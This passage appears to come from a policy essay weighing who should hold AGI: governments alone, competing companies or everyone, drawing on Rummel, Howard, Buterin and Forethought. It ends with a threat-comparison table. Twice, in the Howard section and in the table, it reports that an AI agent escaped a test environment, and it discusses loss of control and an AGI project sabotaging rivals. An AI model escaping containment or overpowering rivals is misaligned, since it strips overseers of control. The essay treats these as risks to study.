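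The type of government also matters a lot. About three quarters of the deaths in Rummel's original count came from four regimes, in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and China under two successive governments. He concluded that governments with more power over their citizens kill more of them, and that democracies are the least likely to do so. If so, a world where only well-run democracies could build AGI could be fairly safe. But the policy would also let other existing governments build it, and if the coup argument is right, AGI could make some democracies less democratic.

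#### Biological weapons

Governments have also done much more harm with biological weapons than terrorists have. During the Second World War, Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Japanese forces also spread plague and other diseases in China, and estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For years, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, failed to kill anyone with biological weapons.

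Even if only governments can build a weapon, the people who work for them could misuse it. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, and that the anthrax came from a government programme. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

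#### Nuclear near misses

The nuclear powers have come close to using their weapons by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the captain of a submerged Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

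Historians disagree about how near any of these came to war. Other safeguards might have worked if Arkhipov or Petrov had acted differently, which is partly why estimates of the yearly risk vary so much. But both cases depended on a person who hesitated. An AGI might spot a faulty satellite sooner than Petrov did, but it might also act on a false warning before anyone had time to think, especially if a government had handed it the decision for fear that a rival's AI would be faster.

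### Wide access as a check on power

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from a technology have historically come from the people who control it. The record of governments supports this claim. Several writers argue that giving everyone the technology would be safer, but that doesn't follow from the historical record.

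In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responds to proposals to license the most powerful models. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can do harm as well as good, so a regulator who wants to guarantee safety must keep the model itself from the public and offer only a restricted service. Insiders would still have the full model, which is far more useful, and could use it to build the next one, so their advantage would grow.

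Anyone who wanted power would then try to get the full model. Companies and governments could pay to train their own, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million in 2023, and criminals could bribe, blackmail or hack their way in. Ambitious people would seek jobs in the organisations that held it. Law-abiding citizens would be left out. Howard compares this to the centuries before the Enlightenment, when a small elite controlled education and political power, and fears that only violence could undo such an imbalance.

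His alternative is to publish the models and punish people who misuse them. He argues that most people are not malicious, so far more would use AI to protect themselves and each other than to attack. Independent experts could find dangers that a single company had missed, as they do with open-source software.

If models are as easy to copy as Howard says, no government could keep AGI to itself for long, and the extreme concentration of power he fears might be brief. He could answer that the insiders could do lasting damage in a few years, particularly if they built a surveillance system.

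Some of Howard's premises have aged badly. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until somebody uses them, but an OpenAI agent has since escaped from a test environment. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. That estimate looks much too low now.

The larger problem is that more defenders help only where defence is possible, which is doubtful against biological attacks. And access to the same model weights would not give citizens as much power as a government with data centres. They would also need a fairer share of the chips to check its power.

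### Buterin's decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts defence before access. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that protect people, and for choosing those that don't require a central authority. He calls this philosophy "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

He illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has stopped earlier outbreaks. This time the virus gets further, but pocket devices can already detect it in the air, filters clean the air in most buildings, and any modern clinic can make a vaccine from published instructions. People put on masks when their devices sound an alarm. The virus disappears within two months, without anyone having to order a lockdown.

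Buterin has three main objections to relying on governments instead. First, the central authority may itself cause the disaster. He mentions the possibility that Covid came from research funded by several governments, although its origin is still disputed. Second, safety laws tend to exempt a government's own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Third, restraint is unstable unless a government is totalitarian, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear nonproliferation has worked so far but doesn't expect such policies to work forever.

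He is equally critical of people who want to decentralise AI without caring about defence. If attacking is easy, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and then never gives up power. Wide access to AGI could lead to the surveillance that supporters of wide access most want to avoid. After one AI-assisted epidemic, voters might accept cameras and searches they would have rejected a year earlier. Limited restrictions now could therefore preserve more freedom than waiting until an emergency leads to a crackdown.

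That reply is strongest for weapons with no good defence. It's weaker for software, where Buterin's approach could make attacks less damaging before the public demands drastic measures. Many of his defensive tools would take years to develop and deploy, as the examples of masks, vaccines and security updates showed.

Buterin recognises this problem and would accept a fairly forceful backup if AI progressed too quickly. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military links, all signed a permit each week. Withholding the permit could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two while people prepared. The permit would apply to all of these chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' data centres and keep its own running.

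This removes one temptation to abuse the system, but a government able to make its own chips could leave out the lock. The plan would also deliberately exempt small groups with gaming cards. It could therefore slow frontier AI development without protecting anyone from an AGI that had already leaked.

By the end of 2025, Buterin was writing more directly about power. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reported his view that preventing the concentration of power is key to safe technological progress.

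### One project or several?

Governments and the public could share power over AGI without giving it to everyone. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project, closely tied to the American government, with several competing ones. It is a rough research note by Hadshar and Davidson, who later wrote about coups with a third researcher.

Merging Western developers into one project would end most of the racing among them, although teams inside it might still compete. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States combined its chips and gained a longer lead, it could slow down later, when the systems became dangerous, without falling behind. But a single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the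 supply of chips. An American president might also find it politically difficult to pause after telling voters that the project had to beat China.

Theft involves a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer security systems to defend and can use the government's best protection. But it is also a more valuable target, and if it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to guard. Hadshar and Davidson think theft would become harder but the motive for it stronger. A single project would probably be better at keeping out criminals than at keeping out China.

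Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did. A single project with a 40% chance would be four times as likely to lose its weights as any one of the five, but still slightly safer than all five together.

The clearest difference is that a single project would concentrate power more than competing developers would. Competing developers have to sell good models to keep their customers, so the public gets access to advanced AI. They also have the expertise and motive to expose each other's wrongdoing. A single project could imitate some of this by letting companies refine its models and sell the results, or by accepting legal limits on its political activity. But its leaders could reverse these policies once they no longer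 needed anyone's support.

Forethought's best guess is that a single AGI project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought stresses its uncertainty about this, but says readers shouldn't be very confident in the opposite view.

The conclusion assumes that an AI takeover is fairly unlikely. If each project were likely to lose control of its AI, having fewer projects could matter more than a balance of power among them. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately gives only the case against centralisation, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to agree on when there are several developers.

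Having several AGI projects is also very different from giving everyone access. Five companies can watch each other, and a government can regulate all five. Most of the benefit of having rivals probably comes from the first few, while the risk of misuse keeps rising as thousands more people get AGI. So the argument about power supports having more than one holder of AGI, but does little to show that everyone should have it.

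### Could a state-only world last?

Governments often lose secrets to other governments. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from his employer in the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In both cases the recipients were governments, and they still needed years and large factories to use what they obtained.

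People can use stolen software without needing a factory. The American National Security Agency secretly developed EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Within a month it was part of WannaCry, ransomware that spread to some 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

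This is a better precedent for AGI than plutonium is. A government with excellent security lost control of a digital weapon, and anyone could then download it. AGI would be a far larger file and much better protected. But it would stay under state control only if every government that had it kept it secure, year after year. If nine governments each had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 17% in the first year and 84% over ten years.

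A government might also deliberately give copies of AGI to allies, or to a militia that fights on its behalf. Companies would probably help build and maintain the systems, so contractors would have access too. Each new country that acquired AGI would add its own staff, suppliers and allies as possible sources of leaks.

Even without a leak, falling training costs would force governments to widen their controls every year, as Toner warned. Howard thought strict licensing would require surveillance of all the world's computers, because people could link their own machines over the internet to train a model.

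The growth of data centres is a reason to expect the opposite. *All Watched Over* (2026), from the same blog as the July essay, points out that AI is getting bigger and more centralised, whereas the computers of the 1970s became smaller and spread to people's homes. Its author worries that power may by default end up with a few organisations or with AI itself. Rising costs could keep the newest AGI, but not older systems, in a few hands for a long time.

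A state-only world could also end with a single government in control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The first project to build AGI might then be able to stop every other one by sabotage, persuasion or force. That project could share power afterwards, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could make it. This scenario depends on one project having a clear lead and progressing very fast, because otherwise other governments would have time to respond.

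Governments would first have to establish a monopoly on AGI. They could take over the companies that hold the best systems today, but they could not recall the open-weight models already in circulation. If those models were good enough for an attack, governments would be unable to remove that danger by monopolizing AGI.

### The two worlds and the present compared

The ratings below are judgements of how the three worlds compare with one another. "Evidence" means something comparable has happened, with AI or an older technology. "Argument" means the claim depends on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. The state-only column assumes that several rival governments hold AGI and keep the weights secure.

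| Threat | State-only world | Present company-led world | Wide-access world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate misuse** | **Lower from small groups.** Evidence: no nuclear terrorism since 1945. **Still serious from governments.** Evidence: mass killings and biological weapons programmes. | **Medium.** Evidence: criminals and spies use AI, but nobody has documented a mass killing with it. Argument: stronger models could change this. | **Highest.** Evidence: open-weight models can build working exploits. Argument: AGI would let far more people attempt mass killing. |
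| **Accident or loss of control** | **Medium to high.** Argument: there are fewer builders, but they race in secret and few outsiders can check their work. | **Medium to high.** Evidence: an agent has escaped from a test environment. Argument: competition could lead to something much worse. | **Highest.** Evidence: nobody can recall published weights. Argument: the least careful builder decides for everyone. |
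| **Conflict between states** | **High.** Evidence: nuclear near misses. Argument: a lead in AGI could tempt rivals to strike first. | **Medium, and probably rising.** Evidence: the United States restricts China's access to chips. Argument: the rivalry could turn into war as AGI gets closer. | **Unclear.** Argument: a lead matters less if everyone can copy it, but victims may blame the wrong country for an attack. |
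| **Seizure of power** | **Highest.** Evidence: governments with few limits on their power have killed millions. Argument: AGI could replace the people who might refuse orders. | **Medium.** Argument: rivals and outside experts provide some check, but a company's leaders or a president could still use AI to take control. | **Lowest at first.** Argument: nobody has a monopoly, although whoever owns the most chips keeps an advantage and a major attack could lead to mass surveillance. |
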